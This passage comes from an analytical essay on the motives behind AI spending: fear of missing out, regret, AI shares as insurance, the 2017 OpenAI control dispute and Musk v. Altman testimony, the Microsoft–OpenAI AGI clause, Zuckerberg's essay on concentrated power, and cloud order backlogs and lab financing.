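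Field describes this motive well but calls it fear of missing out. Joe Fath, a partner at the venture capital firm Eclipse, tells Field that boards are asking their chief executives what they are doing about AI. If the business deteriorates and the company is not spending on AI, he expects the executives to face heavy criticism, even though nobody knows what the returns will be. Field ends by saying that if too much investment turns out to be the mistake, "at least everyone was doing it". Fath's account is an informed investor's impression of what happens in boardrooms, not evidence from a particular board.

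Reputational herding explains the behaviour of hired chief executives better than that of founders. Andy Jassy and Satya Nadella could lose their jobs for missing out on AI, but Mark Zuckerberg's voting control of Meta protects him from dismissal even if he fails with a strategy his rivals avoided. He may still care what other founders, investors and the engineers he wants to hire think of him, but that is a much weaker threat than losing his job.

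By the autumn of 2026, copying rivals had also become less safe. Subhani reports that Alphabet's shares fell by as much as 13% after its October 28 results, wiping out about $500 billion of market value. Revenue had grown 25%, but investors disliked the heavy capital expenditure and negative free cash flow. If executives copy one another to keep investors' approval, such reactions should eventually make them stop. Hoffman (2026) argues in *Hyperscalers won’t stop spending until shareholders make them* that only shareholders will end the spending.

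One bad day for Alphabet's shares, though, does not show executives that it is safe to be the first to cut spending. Shareholders who punish every company for spending may punish a company even more if it stops and then loses customers. This herd behaviour could last until several companies have an excuse to cut back together.

### Regret and relative wealth

Regret is the pain of comparing what happened with what would have happened after a different choice. Suppose a stake in AI costs $200 billion and returns $1,000 billion if AI succeeds, but nothing if it fails. A company that stays out misses a profit of $800 billion if AI succeeds, while a company that invests loses $200 billion if it fails. Someone who counts only money should invest if the chance of success is above 20%.

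If regret grows faster than the amount lost or missed, a leader will invest at a lower chance of success. For example, if regret rises with the square of the amount, missing $800 billion hurts 16 times as much as losing $200 billion, and the leader invests if the chance of success is above one in 17, or about 6%. A leader who only wanted to minimise the worst possible regret would invest however small the chance. Zuckerberg's remark that spending too little was the greater risk would be consistent with that aim, but also with comparing only the sums of money.

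People who care about relative wealth compare themselves with others, rather than with how they would have fared had they chosen differently, as they do in regret. *Technological innovation and real investment booms and busts* (DeMarzo, Kaniel and Kremer, 2007) shows that people who dislike risk and make no errors can still invest too much in a risky new technology, even when they should expect to lose money on it. They care about relative wealth because they will later compete with everyone else for things nobody can buy in advance.

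For example, suppose every family in a town has $400,000 and a house costs $300,000. All but one of them invest $50,000 each in a start-up that has a one-in-eight chance of paying each investor $350,000 and otherwise pays nothing. The average payoff is $43,750, so each investor loses $6,250 on average. But if the start-up succeeds, the investors each have $700,000 and bid the price of a house up to $600,000. The family that stayed out still has $400,000 and can no longer buy a house. If a house is worth more than $650,000 to that family, it does better on average by joining the losing investment.

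In the model by DeMarzo and colleagues, the riskiest technologies attract the most excess investment because they have the greatest potential to make a person's neighbours rich while that person gets no richer. DeMarzo says in *How the Fear of Missing Out Makes Investors Risk Blind*, an October 2007 article from Stanford's business school, that "investors fear being poor when everyone around them is rich". The article gives fibre optics and internet infrastructure as examples. DeMarzo says such high-risk stocks are likely to go bust in seven cases out of eight, and that people buy them hoping for the eighth.

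There is some experimental support for this. In *Relative Performance Information in Asset Markets*, Haruvy ran laboratory trading games and found that bubbles grew larger when players learned the highest payoff in their market than when they compared themselves with worse performers. Haruvy suggests that players who compare themselves with the winner see their own results as losses and take more risk to recover them. Heads of AI companies constantly read about one another's valuations, but they have much more information and much more money at stake than laboratory players, so the experiment only hints at how they might behave.

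Fear of missing out can be a sensible response to scarcity, because companies compete for things whose price depends on how rich their rivals are. If its competitors made a fortune from AI, a company that had stayed out would have to bid against them for researchers, chips and electricity. Sequoia Capital describes smaller builders who worry that Microsoft and Amazon will buy up the land, power, diesel generators and cooling systems and leave them no second chance.

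The evidence that fear of missing out drives AI companies is thinner than the number of headlines suggests. In TechFinitive's *AI is just FOMO*, the AI critic Alex Hanna blames the boom on a decision "to go down this path of FOMO". But the interview also attributes the continuing hype to investors' and technology companies' need to recover the huge sums they have already put in. Unlike fear of missing out, which is a reason to start spending, that need only gives them a reason to continue.

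There is better evidence about the people who fund the labs. Field recounts that Brad Gerstner, an investor in OpenAI, asked Sam Altman on a podcast how a company with $13 billion in revenue could make $1.4 trillion in commitments. Altman replied that revenue was well above $13 billion and offered to find a buyer if Gerstner wanted to sell his shares. His answer depends on other investors being anxious to get in, but it is weak evidence of what Altman himself fears.

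### AI shares as insurance

People who expect AI to take their income have another reason to want a share in it. In *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026), investors buy AI shares as partial insurance against a singularity, defined here as a sudden jump in AI productivity that displaces a typical household's income and consumption. Chen works at the US Federal Reserve Board, but the paper does not represent the Board's views. AI agents wrote most of the text and the analysis from Chen's outline.

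In the main example, a singularity raises the economy's total consumption by 50%, but the household keeps only half of its previous share. Its consumption therefore falls by 25% (0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75). Dividends on AI shares grow to 3.2 times their old level, while dividends on other shares grow by only 20%. The household is so risk-averse that an extra dollar is worth about 3.2 times as much to it after this loss as before. AI shares pay out most when the household most needs the money, so it is willing to pay more for them today.

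The model expresses this as a price-dividend ratio, which is the price of a share divided by its yearly dividend:

| Yearly chance of a singularity | AI shares | Other shares | AI shares relative to others | The same, if one singularity in five causes extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.4 | 9.8 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.5% | 15.5 | 11.1 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 1% | 26.5 | 13.3 | 2.0 | 1.7 |

A 1% yearly chance is enough to make AI shares twice as expensive as others for the same dividend. The possibility of extinction reduces this difference because nobody would collect dividends afterwards. AI shares are only partial insurance, since ordinary investors can't buy founders' stakes or most shares in private labs. The paper also argues that households without enough insurance might prefer to block AI development altogether, a result that Chen says holds if the model leaves out extinction.

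The evidence for this motive is weak so far. The NASDAQ, a US stock index with many technology companies, has risen about 50% more than the broader S&P 500 since 2015, as the model predicts. But part of the difference reflects higher earnings, as the paper acknowledges, and the S&P 500 also contains many AI companies.

This kind of insurance may explain why people buy AI shares, but not why leaders build AI. In Chen's model, founders already hold the private stakes that households cannot buy, and they gain from the event households are insuring against. Household demand for shares may still affect spending indirectly, by raising AI companies' valuations and making it cheaper for founders to fund development. To raise $50 billion, a company worth $1 trillion has to sell 5% of itself, while one worth $2 trillion has to sell only 2.5%.

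### Companies that buy AI and companies that build it

The most widely quoted figure about fear of missing out comes from IBM (2025), which surveyed 2,000 chief executives in 33 countries and 24 industries between February and April of that year. Of these, 64% acknowledged that the risk of falling behind leads them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understand their value. Yet only 37% thought it better to be "fast and wrong" than "right and slow". The executives surveyed reported that 25% of their AI projects had delivered the expected return in recent years and that 16% had spread across the whole company.

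Most of these executives run companies that buy AI. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* suggests that most large American firms use AI through cloud platforms and other suppliers' models, so their adoption has little to do with their capital expenditure. A retailer that pays for a chatbot too early wastes some money and annoys its customers. Committing $200 billion to data centres is a very different decision, and a sample drawn from 24 industries could contain very few people who have faced it.

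The survey does not support the headline of *Most AI Spending Due to Fear of Falling Behind, According to IBM* (Mousicos, 2025). The 64% is a share of executives, not of spending, and the question concerned "some technologies", not AI in particular. The article also mentions Meta's plan to spend $64–72 billion in 2025, as though the survey helped to explain it. IBM sells AI and advice about it, so it has an interest in publicising executives' fear of falling behind, although that does not make their answers false. In the foreword, its vice chairman warns that leaders who are not using AI are choosing not to compete.

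The survey may still be indirectly relevant to frontier labs and hyperscalers. If buyers purchase AI before they know whether it is useful, their fear of missing out adds to the builders' revenue. A cloud company can then respond rationally to customers who are copying one another. Mousicos notes that spending by companies like Meta could persuade other businesses that they should invest in AI too. In that case, the builders' spending would help create the demand that seems to justify it.

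Fortune (2025) reported that some people argued there was no AI bubble, since suppliers of chips, data centres and AI services could not keep up with demand. Shortages are good evidence that the customers are real, but weaker evidence that demand will last, because some may be buying out of fear of being left behind. Renewals are more informative, since a company that pays again after using a product for two years has had time to find out whether it works.

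### Wanting a share and wanting command

Unlike someone who wants control, someone who fears missing out is satisfied with a share of the gains. An investor who holds AI shares to insure a salary against AI doesn't need voting rights. In the housing example, a family is safe as soon as it holds the same investment as its neighbours, even if the investment fails, because they all become poorer together. Matching everyone else doesn't reassure a leader who fears that one rival will control the winning system, because if four companies spend the same amount and one wins, the other three still lose.

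Fear of missing out should therefore draw companies towards the average, and should weaken once they own a large enough stake in another successful company. The desire for control should instead make leaders try to get ahead and hesitate to accept a stake without a vote.

In October 2025, Satya Nadella seemed driven more by fear of missing out, or by ordinary demand, than by fear that a rival would control AGI. According to Field, he told investors that he did not expect AGI, as Microsoft's contract defined it, "anytime soon", but Microsoft still told them to expect higher spending. Someone who thinks AGI is distant has little reason to fear that a rival is about to control it, but may badly want a share of a growing cloud market.

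The distinction between wanting a share and wanting control blurs when the gain is very large, because a leader who at first wanted only a share might then need some control to protect its value. Zuckerberg's public remarks moved roughly in this direction between 2025 and 2026. Concern with rank has a similar effect, because a founder who wants to be the richest, rather than as rich as other founders, can't stop at an equal share.

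Leaders who copy their rivals can also come to believe that winner-take-most AI is likely enough to justify investing for control. Suppose a leader puts the chance of such an AI at 5%, which is odds of one to 19. Two rivals then make very large investments, and the leader treats each as the result of an independent study that is right two times in three. The odds rise to four to 19, or about 17%, which is above the 10% at which a $200 billion outlay broke even in the earlier example with $20 trillion at stake. Yet those rivals may have had doubts too, and may have invested for their cloud customers or because their boards expected it. A leader's fear of losing control of the future can therefore be sincere even if much of it came from watching people who were only trying not to be left behind.

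## What founders and executives have said and done about control

The fear that a rival would control AI began before the industry's budgets grew so large. On May 25, 2015, Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was almost certainly no. If AI was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a Manhattan Project for AI, with the technology belonging to the world through a non-profit.

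A month later Altman proposed that a foundation own the technology and use it for the good of the world. Five people would decide what that meant in unclear cases: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. In December 2015 Altman and Musk announced OpenAI, with Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever among the other founders.

These emails, which became public through Musk's later lawsuit, are good evidence that OpenAI began as an answer to Google. OpenAI had no product or customers in 2015, so demand can't explain its founding. The emails are weaker evidence of what Altman himself wanted, because he was writing to a possible backer who already feared AI, and appealing to that fear was likely to work.

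Musk traces OpenAI's origin to an argument with Larry Page, Google's co-founder. Reuters' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* (2026) reports that Musk testified he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. In Musk's account, Page said this would be fine as long as AI survived, and called him a "speciesist" for caring more about people. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that Musk also told the court he had met President Obama in 2015 to warn him about AI. If Musk remembers Page correctly, his fear of Google controlling AI was hard to separate from his fear of people losing control of it, because Google's co-founder might not mind if they did. But this is Musk's own memory of a private conversation, and he gave it while suing a competitor.

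Emails from the time are more reliable. OpenAI (2024) published many of them to defend itself against Musk's lawsuit. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind's chance of succeeding rose every year and would probably pass 10% within two or three years. He added that it was far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them, and urged OpenAI to hire the best people and work with more urgency. His reasoning was similar to the spending rule, since a fairly small chance that a rival would succeed was enough to make him hurry.

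### The talks that broke down in 2017

By the summer of 2017 OpenAI's founders had learned that they would need far more computing power than a charity could easily pay for. In July Sutskever, the lab's leading scientist, told Musk and Brockman that AGI might ultimately take less than $10 billion of hardware, and advised them to secure an overwhelming hardware advantage. Nine days later Musk forwarded an article about China's plans to lead the world in AI. He wrote that the Chinese would do whatever it took to obtain OpenAI's work, and that this might be another reason to change course. The founders agreed to set up a for-profit company, then spent six weeks arguing about who would control it.

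Musk wanted a majority of the shares and to be chief executive. In early September Shivon Zilis, his liaison with the lab, told Brockman that Musk sounded fairly firm about holding between 50% and 60%. He would appoint four directors, while Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would hold three seats. Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". OpenAI's commentary quotes only the first half of that sentence, though the whole email is printed below it.

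The numbers in Musk's email support both readings of his intentions. Four directors out of seven would have given him 57% of the votes. He expected the board to grow to 12 or even 16 members, "if this board really ends up deciding the fate of the world", and with 16 his share would have fallen to 25%, which he called his minimum comfort level. But each new director would have needed the approval of all but one of the existing directors, so any two of Musk's four appointees could have stopped the board from growing and preserved his majority.

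On September 20 Sutskever and Brockman sent Musk and Altman an email headed "Honest Thoughts". They warned Musk that the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They wrote that he had said he didn't want such control, but the negotiation had shown how much it mattered to him. By their account, he had insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know who was in charge, even though he said he hated the job. They shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, might create what they called an "AGI dictatorship", so it made no sense to them to build a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose.

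Musk had apparently told them that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They replied that the company would matter much more than any individual once it was on track to build AGI. In 2023 the ability to leave did give OpenAI's staff power, but they used it to bring Altman back.

Sutskever and Brockman also criticized Altman. They couldn't understand why he wanted to be chief executive, since his reasons kept changing, and they asked him whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it related to his political goals. They admitted that the prospect of a financial return within two or three years had driven their own decisions, and that they had not pressed the question of control because they thought their own shares were good enough.

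That admission makes the email unusually valuable as evidence, because people trying to look good rarely admit that money swayed them, and the lawsuit was still years away. The email also shows two people who were at first content with a share of the gains but came to think control mattered more. They offered to give up their shares and personal control, and to make themselves easy to dismiss, if that would keep Musk involved.

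Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough. He said they could do something on their own or continue as a non-profit, but he would stop paying until they committed to stay, because otherwise he would be a fool who was funding their start-up for free. In January 2018 he told them that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google" and that everyone except Google would become irrelevant without immediate and dramatic action. He proposed merging it into Tesla, his car company, and resigned from the board in February. That December he said OpenAI had no chance of mattering unless its methods and resources changed dramatically, and that it needed billions of dollars a year.

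If Musk had feared only Google's control, he would have had a reason to keep funding OpenAI whoever ran it. He preferred Tesla, which he ran, so it looks more like he wanted control himself, though he may have sincerely believed that only Tesla could raise enough money. He was wrong about Google's lead, because within five years OpenAI had released ChatGPT and Google was trying to catch up.

### What the witnesses swore to

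Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, and the case went to trial in Oakland, California, in late April 2026. Brockman testified that at a meeting in August 2017, Musk said his business experience entitled him to a majority stake and that he needed $80 billion to build a city on Mars. "In the end, he needed full control," Brockman said, according to Cyprus Mail. Musk walked out of the meeting because he disliked a proposed division of the shares.

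A city on Mars is one of the few projects expensive enough to give a billionaire a use for more money. To raise $80 billion from a stake of 50% to 60%, Musk would have needed OpenAI to be worth $133 billion to $160 billion. By May 2026 its valuation was $852 billion. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) also gives a more ordinary reason for his demand. Musk said he needed full control because he had suffered in the past from not having it.

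Altman testified on May 12 that OpenAI's founders had thought no one person should control AGI, "no matter how good their intents are" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). In testimony quoted by DW, he said Musk had at first suggested taking 90% of the shares and had always wanted a majority. When the others asked what would happen to his control if he died, Musk answered that he might pass it on to his children, which Altman called a "hair-raising" moment.

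Musk didn't deny asking for control. Bloomberg's *Musk Recounts Losing Trust in Motives of OpenAI’s Other Leaders* (2026) quotes him as saying that "initial control would make sense" for someone who was providing almost all the money, and that he would have lost it as other investors joined. He said his co-founders' real aim was to own as many shares as possible. So the two sides disagreed mainly about whether he would have given up control. Altman testified that Musk refused to sign a contract promising to do so, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* also reports Altman's testimony that, in his experience, the founders of successful start-ups rarely give up power.

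Musk's lawyers had their own evidence about Brockman's interest in money. In 2017 he wrote in his diary, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?", and by the time he testified, his stake in OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion. In another entry, from November 2017, he wrote that the "true answer" was that he and Sutskever wanted Musk out, but also that it would be "pretty morally bankrupt" to turn the non-profit into a company without him. OpenAI replies that Brockman was working out how to answer Musk's demand that they commit to the non-profit, and that they never told Musk they had accepted his terms.

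Money explains Altman's behaviour less well, because he says he has no direct stake in OpenAI, only an indirect one through Y Combinator. Power might explain more of it. Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed him in 2023, cited concerns about his honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight. Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo that year accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". When Musk's lawyer asked whether he always told the truth, Altman said he was sure there had been times when he did not (Ruwitch, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*).

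On May 18 the nine jurors took only two hours to reject Musk's claims, finding that he had sued after the three-year time limit. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the verdict was advisory, but the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, agreed with it and dismissed the case. Musk said he would appeal. Because the case was dismissed over the time limit, the court did not decide whether Altman and Brockman had broken a promise to run a charity. A verdict on that question would still not have explained why any of the founders wanted control.

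The testimony deserves less weight than the emails. Each witness was recalling conversations from almost nine years earlier and had a great deal to lose. Musk, whose own lab competed with OpenAI, was asking for up to $150 billion in damages, payable to OpenAI's charitable arm, and for the removal of Altman and Brockman. Brockman and Altman agree about Mars and about Musk's children, but they were on the same side of the case. The emails may also give a partial picture, since each side's lawyers drew attention to the ones that helped them.

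The sums at stake in 2017 were also much smaller than today's. Sutskever's plan for the following year called for at most $12 million of new hardware and $5–6 million in running costs. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, which is nearly 2,800 times as much and five times what Sutskever thought all the hardware for AGI might cost. Musk contributed about $38 million in total, which Amazon's capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026 exceeded in a little over an hour. People who fought over control of a small laboratory may have different motives when they run a company with thousands of staff, large debts and waiting customers. The emails show that fear of someone else's control was present at the start, but they don't show that it decides budgets now.

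The documents point to more than one motive. Musk's draft terms show that he wanted control, or at least a great deal of influence. Brockman's diary shows that he was interested in money. Brockman also wrote to Musk in January 2018 that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", and that OpenAI was not willing to destroy the world in a close race. This sounds like sincere concern for safety, though it came under the heading "Moral high ground", which he called the lab's biggest tool. Anthony Aguirre, whose Future of Life Institute campaigns against the race to superintelligence, may well be right to blame both power and money. He told Axios that the motive was power, and then that the trial showed the corrupting influence of large piles of money (*In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost*).

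### A contract about AGI

Microsoft and OpenAI wrote their expectations about AGI into a contract. Their agreements are a useful check on what people say, because a company gives something up when it signs. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces the terms back to Microsoft's first investment in 2019. At that time, OpenAI planned to license only some "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, whose commercial rights would not extend to any AGI that OpenAI built.

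OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, a definition that is hard to apply in a contract. According to a December 2024 news report, OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed in 2023 that AGI would exist only once OpenAI had systems able to earn its earliest investors the maximum profits they were entitled to under its profit cap, about $100 billion in all. The clause still denied Microsoft rights to AGI, but under this definition Microsoft would lose its rights only when OpenAI could pay it in full.

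Microsoft's Satya Nadella worried about depending on OpenAI. In April 2022, as Microsoft prepared to invest another $10 billion, he warned colleagues by email that OpenAI might do to Microsoft what Microsoft had once done to IBM. IBM had let Microsoft supply the operating system for its personal computer, and Microsoft went on to dominate the industry. GeekWire reports that Nadella testified that Microsoft was taking "a massive dependency on OpenAI" and wanted access to what the partnership produced. He feared losing control to a rival, but this is an ordinary commercial fear that doesn't require believing in superintelligence. Microsoft also expected a large share of the gains. A memo to its board in January 2023 projected a return of $92 billion on a total investment of $13 billion.

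Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and Microsoft reportedly worried that it would declare AGI too early (Fortune, 2025). An agreement that month (Microsoft, 2025) required an independent panel of experts to confirm any such declaration. It extended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI, and let Microsoft pursue AGI alone or with other partners. Microsoft's exclusive rights would still end when OpenAI reached AGI.

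One would expect these terms from a company that feared being shut out. They gave Microsoft the right to use an AGI but not control over it. Nadella told investors that same month that he did not expect AGI soon, so Microsoft may have regarded the new rights mostly as insurance.

Six months later the two companies dropped the distinction. Under terms Microsoft (2026) announced on April 27, its licence still runs until 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud provider. Microsoft stops sharing revenue with OpenAI, but OpenAI keeps paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes those words to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies, and they are hard to read any other way.

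Microsoft and OpenAI gave up the AGI clause in exchange for predictable payments and freedom to deal with others. If both had expected AGI within a few years and thought its owner would capture most future wealth, the clause should have been the last thing they agreed to drop. Microsoft said the new agreement offered certainty, which OpenAI also needed as it prepared to sell shares to the public. The agreement is some of the best evidence that large companies can treat AGI as an ordinary commercial matter. It is weaker evidence about OpenAI's own desire for control, because the foundation kept all its power to appoint directors.

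### Zuckerberg's case against concentration

Mark Zuckerberg's essay of August 10, 2026, *The Future is for Everyone*, treats concentrated power as central to nearly every danger from AI. He argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even when they were in the wrong, but if everyone had one, justice would be fairer than it is now. He applies the same reasoning to hacking, business and government. The most dangerous course, in Meta's view, is for leading labs to train powerful models and keep them for themselves.

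Zuckerberg concludes that Meta should help lead. He writes that most other labs build AI for companies and governments, so their leadership would shift power towards large institutions, while Meta's principles would favour individuals. Like Altman in his 2015 email about Google, he argues that somebody will build the technology, that the likely builders would put it to worse use, and that his own organisation must therefore build it.

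The essay also gives a commercial reason for building. Zuckerberg writes that even a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable", because people always want the most advanced model available at a given cost. Such a lead wins customers for two months, which has little to do with who controls the future. A company would want it even if superintelligence were impossible.

Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon* points out that Meta would also benefit from the policies Zuckerberg proposes, which include faster approval of data centres, fewer limits on training data and legal protection for distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). Matt Lane of the campaign group Fight for the Future agrees with Zuckerberg that open-source AI is important, but objects that only Meta will benefit if everyone uses AI that Meta designed (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word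 essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*).

A belief can be both profitable and sincere, so these objections don't show that Zuckerberg is pretending. His promises to give up some control are better evidence of what he believes. Meta released the weights of one model on the day of the essay and promised those of a larger one, which gives up some control over both, and he wants labs to hand unfinished models to the government for review. He also promises a private mode in which even Meta could not see what people tell their AI agents. Meta would lose training data by doing this, since Axios notes that it can currently train on nearly every interaction with its assistant. But Meta hasn't yet given up anything by making promises about future products, and it is releasing only some of its models. Zuckerberg would also still be in charge of the company that makes the AI, even if copies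 of it spread widely.

### Better us than them

Zuckerberg writes, presumably about his rivals, that he does not understand why anyone who expects AI to eliminate most jobs and much of humanity's relevance would rush to build it. Altman called superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" in 2015, the year he co-founded OpenAI. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay in January 2026 that describes in detail how people might lose control of AI or an autocrat might seize power over it. Platformer lists both warnings, and both men have continued to develop AI.

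Founders and executives usually argue that AI will arrive whatever they do, so it is better for careful people to build it than careless ones. Someone who believes this can fear a catastrophe and see that fear as a reason to hurry. Tan's "saviour premium" describes the same motive, which can also lead people to start rival labs. Musk helped to found OpenAI because he distrusted Google. Seven leaders of OpenAI later left to form Anthropic, and in 2023 Musk started xAI to compete with OpenAI. At the trial, Musk's lawyer argued that AI could kill everyone, and the judge called it "ironic" that Musk was building a company in the same field.

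Outsiders have reason to doubt such claims even when they are sincere. If the heads of four labs each believe that theirs is the safest, at least three are wrong. The one who is right may still increase the danger. Suppose a lab working alone would take its time and have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. A more careful founder starts a second lab, and both begin to hurry. The chance of catastrophe is now 40% if the first lab wins and 30% if the second does. If each is equally likely to win, the overall chance has risen from 20% to 35%, even though the second lab is safer than the first.

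The newcomer's entry would be easier to justify if many labs were already racing. If the danger was 40% without the newcomer, and its arrival didn't speed up the others, the same even chance of winning would lower the danger to 35%. The justification therefore depends on how much one more competitor speeds up the rest. Altman could more easily justify joining a race that Google would run anyway than starting one, and in 2015 it was far from clear which he was doing.

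Sutskever and Brockman instead wrote to Musk that a structure that let him become a ruler was a mistake, since the founders could choose another that avoided the risk. They didn't claim that he would rule badly. Their argument applies to any leader who asks for trust, including Altman, who told the court that good intentions were not enough. To address the risk, OpenAI gave its board the power to dismiss the chief executive. The board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he returned five days later.

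## What spending decisions reveal about motives

A company with signed orders for more computing than it can supply has an ordinary business reason to build, whatever its leaders think of AGI. Another motive is needed to explain only the spending that goes beyond customer demand, and the companies' order books give a rough idea of how large that spending is.

### What customers have ordered

An order backlog is the revenue a company still expects from signed customer contracts. Some companies publish their own total, while others publish an accounting figure called the remaining performance obligation (RPO). The two figures can be nearly identical. Sean (2026), in *Revenue Backlog vs RPO*, puts them at $132.5 billion and $132.3 billion for CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, at the end of September 2026.

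Microsoft's backlog from business customers was $677 billion on the same date, 73% more than a year earlier, according to its *FY27 Q1* results. Quarterly revenue at Azure, its cloud business, rose 48% to $33.2 billion. Microsoft would have liked to build faster. *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B* (Bishop, 2026) reports that the company spent $45.2 billion on capital expenditure after forecasting more than $50 billion. Amazon's cloud business says it has sold out its capacity into 2028, according to *Hyperscalers Stack* (Second Order by TKN, 2026).

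These orders are large even beside the cost of the buildings and chips. In the earlier example, $100 billion of equipment with a five-year life had to bring in $45 billion a year to pay for itself. On the same terms, the $170 billion that Microsoft expects to spend in 2026 would have to bring in about $77 billion a year, or $383 billion over five years. Microsoft's $677 billion backlog of signed orders is nearly 1.8 times that. The real margin is thinner, because some of the backlog is for office software and some will pay for data centres that Microsoft built in earlier years. Still, the orders are enough to explain why Microsoft keeps building, without a theory about AGI.

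Meta's spending is harder to explain this way, because Meta builds mainly for itself and has no comparable backlog of customer orders. It can point to revenue that grew 26% in a year and to advertising that improves as its AI does. But no customer has promised to pay for the $135–145 billion that Meta expects to spend in 2026. Nor has any customer promised to pay for what the three cloud companies spend on training their own models, an amount they don't report separately.

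### Who placed the orders

Two customers account for most of the money promised in signed contracts for AI computing. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) adds up these contracts and finds that OpenAI has promised $730.4 billion and Anthropic $671.5 billion. The next largest buyer, Microsoft, has promised $70.9 billion. OpenAI owes all of the roughly $300 billion promised to Oracle.

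Microsoft's backlog grew by about $286 billion in the year to September 2026. OpenAI's $250 billion commitment to Azure, made in October 2025, equals nearly nine tenths of that increase. Herrera (2026) reports in *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* that Anthropic has also promised Microsoft at least $44.9 billion by May 2033, whether or not it uses the computing. Without these two contracts, about $382 billion of the backlog would remain. The 2026 building programme has to earn almost exactly that amount, which would leave nothing for office software or older data centres.

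A lab's order is good evidence of demand if the money comes from the lab's customers. It is much weaker evidence if the financing is circular, with the supplier funding the lab's purchase, because the supplier can then report a full order book even though nobody outside the two companies has paid for anything.

Real deals are more complicated, but some come close. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, describes an agreement that lets Anthropic pay the rent on its chips with notes, which are promises to pay later. Broadcom, the chip supplier, will accept up to $42 billion of these notes at 9% interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt each quarter instead of paying in cash. Broadcom gains a customer but must wait to find out whether that customer can pay. Google's funding for Anthropic is less circular, because Google can make $30 billion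 of it depend on Anthropic's revenue, and therefore on whether other customers are buying.

Nvidia faces the same question on a larger scale. It sold $107.6 billion of data-centre equipment in its third quarter, including $47.5 billion to AI labs and smaller cloud companies known as neoclouds. Tunguz (2026) argues in *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals* that these buyers need Nvidia's financial support. When Nvidia tightened its terms, their share of its data-centre sales fell from 45.3% to 44.1%. If Nvidia's money had been creating most of the demand, their share would probably have fallen further, but one quarter is too short to tell.

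Labs' revenue is a better guide to whether they can pay. Anthropic's was $16.8 billion in the third quarter, up 45% from the previous quarter (Wheatley, 2026, *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B*). That is about $67 billion a year. If Anthropic paid its promised $671.5 billion evenly over seven years, it would owe about $96 billion a year. Its revenue would match that after one more quarter of the same growth, though it has other bills too. OpenAI would owe about $104 billion a year on the same schedule, and its revenue was approaching $50 billion a year at the end of September. Both labs therefore have many paying customers, but OpenAI's promises depend more on customers it doesn't have yet.

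Whether a lab can cancel its spending commitments matters less than it seems to, because a lab that runs out of money can't pay either way. Its suppliers would then own data centres they had built for it. AIStockWire counts $441.7 billion of Anthropic's commitments as non-cancellable, while OpenAI has mostly not disclosed whether it can cancel its own.

Investors seem to know this. On October 8, the Financial Times reported the $50 billion figure for OpenAI's revenue, when investors had been assuming about $70 billion. Only the method of counting had changed, since Anthropic includes sales through cloud partners and OpenAI doesn't. Yet CoreWeave's shares fell 8% that day, Oracle's 6% and Nvidia's 3%, according to *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Other news may have contributed, but a report about one customer should have little effect on the shares of a company with many independent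 customers.

Demand from elsewhere is also growing. OpenAI paid Microsoft $10 billion in the third quarter, according to dasTECHNO's *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026). Even if all of that was for Azure, other customers supplied about 70% of Azure's revenue. Paid users of Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, rose from 20 million to 30 million in the quarter to June, Herrera notes. Millward's *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (2026) reports that the number of Copilot customers using credits billed by consumption grew by more than 75% in the following quarter. Microsoft chose which of these figures to publish, and the last one doesn't measure customers' spending.

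Customer demand can therefore explain most of what the three cloud companies are building now. It explains less of what they have promised to build in the 2030s, and very little of Meta's budget.

### Building because money is cheap

Companies may also build a lot because investors value AI businesses so highly that raising money is cheap. Those valuations could be wrong, but Ricardo Caballero, an economist at MIT, argues that the building itself could make them right. In *Speculative-Growth and the AI “Bubble”* (2026), he describes an economy that can settle at either of two levels with the same technology, depending on what investors believe.

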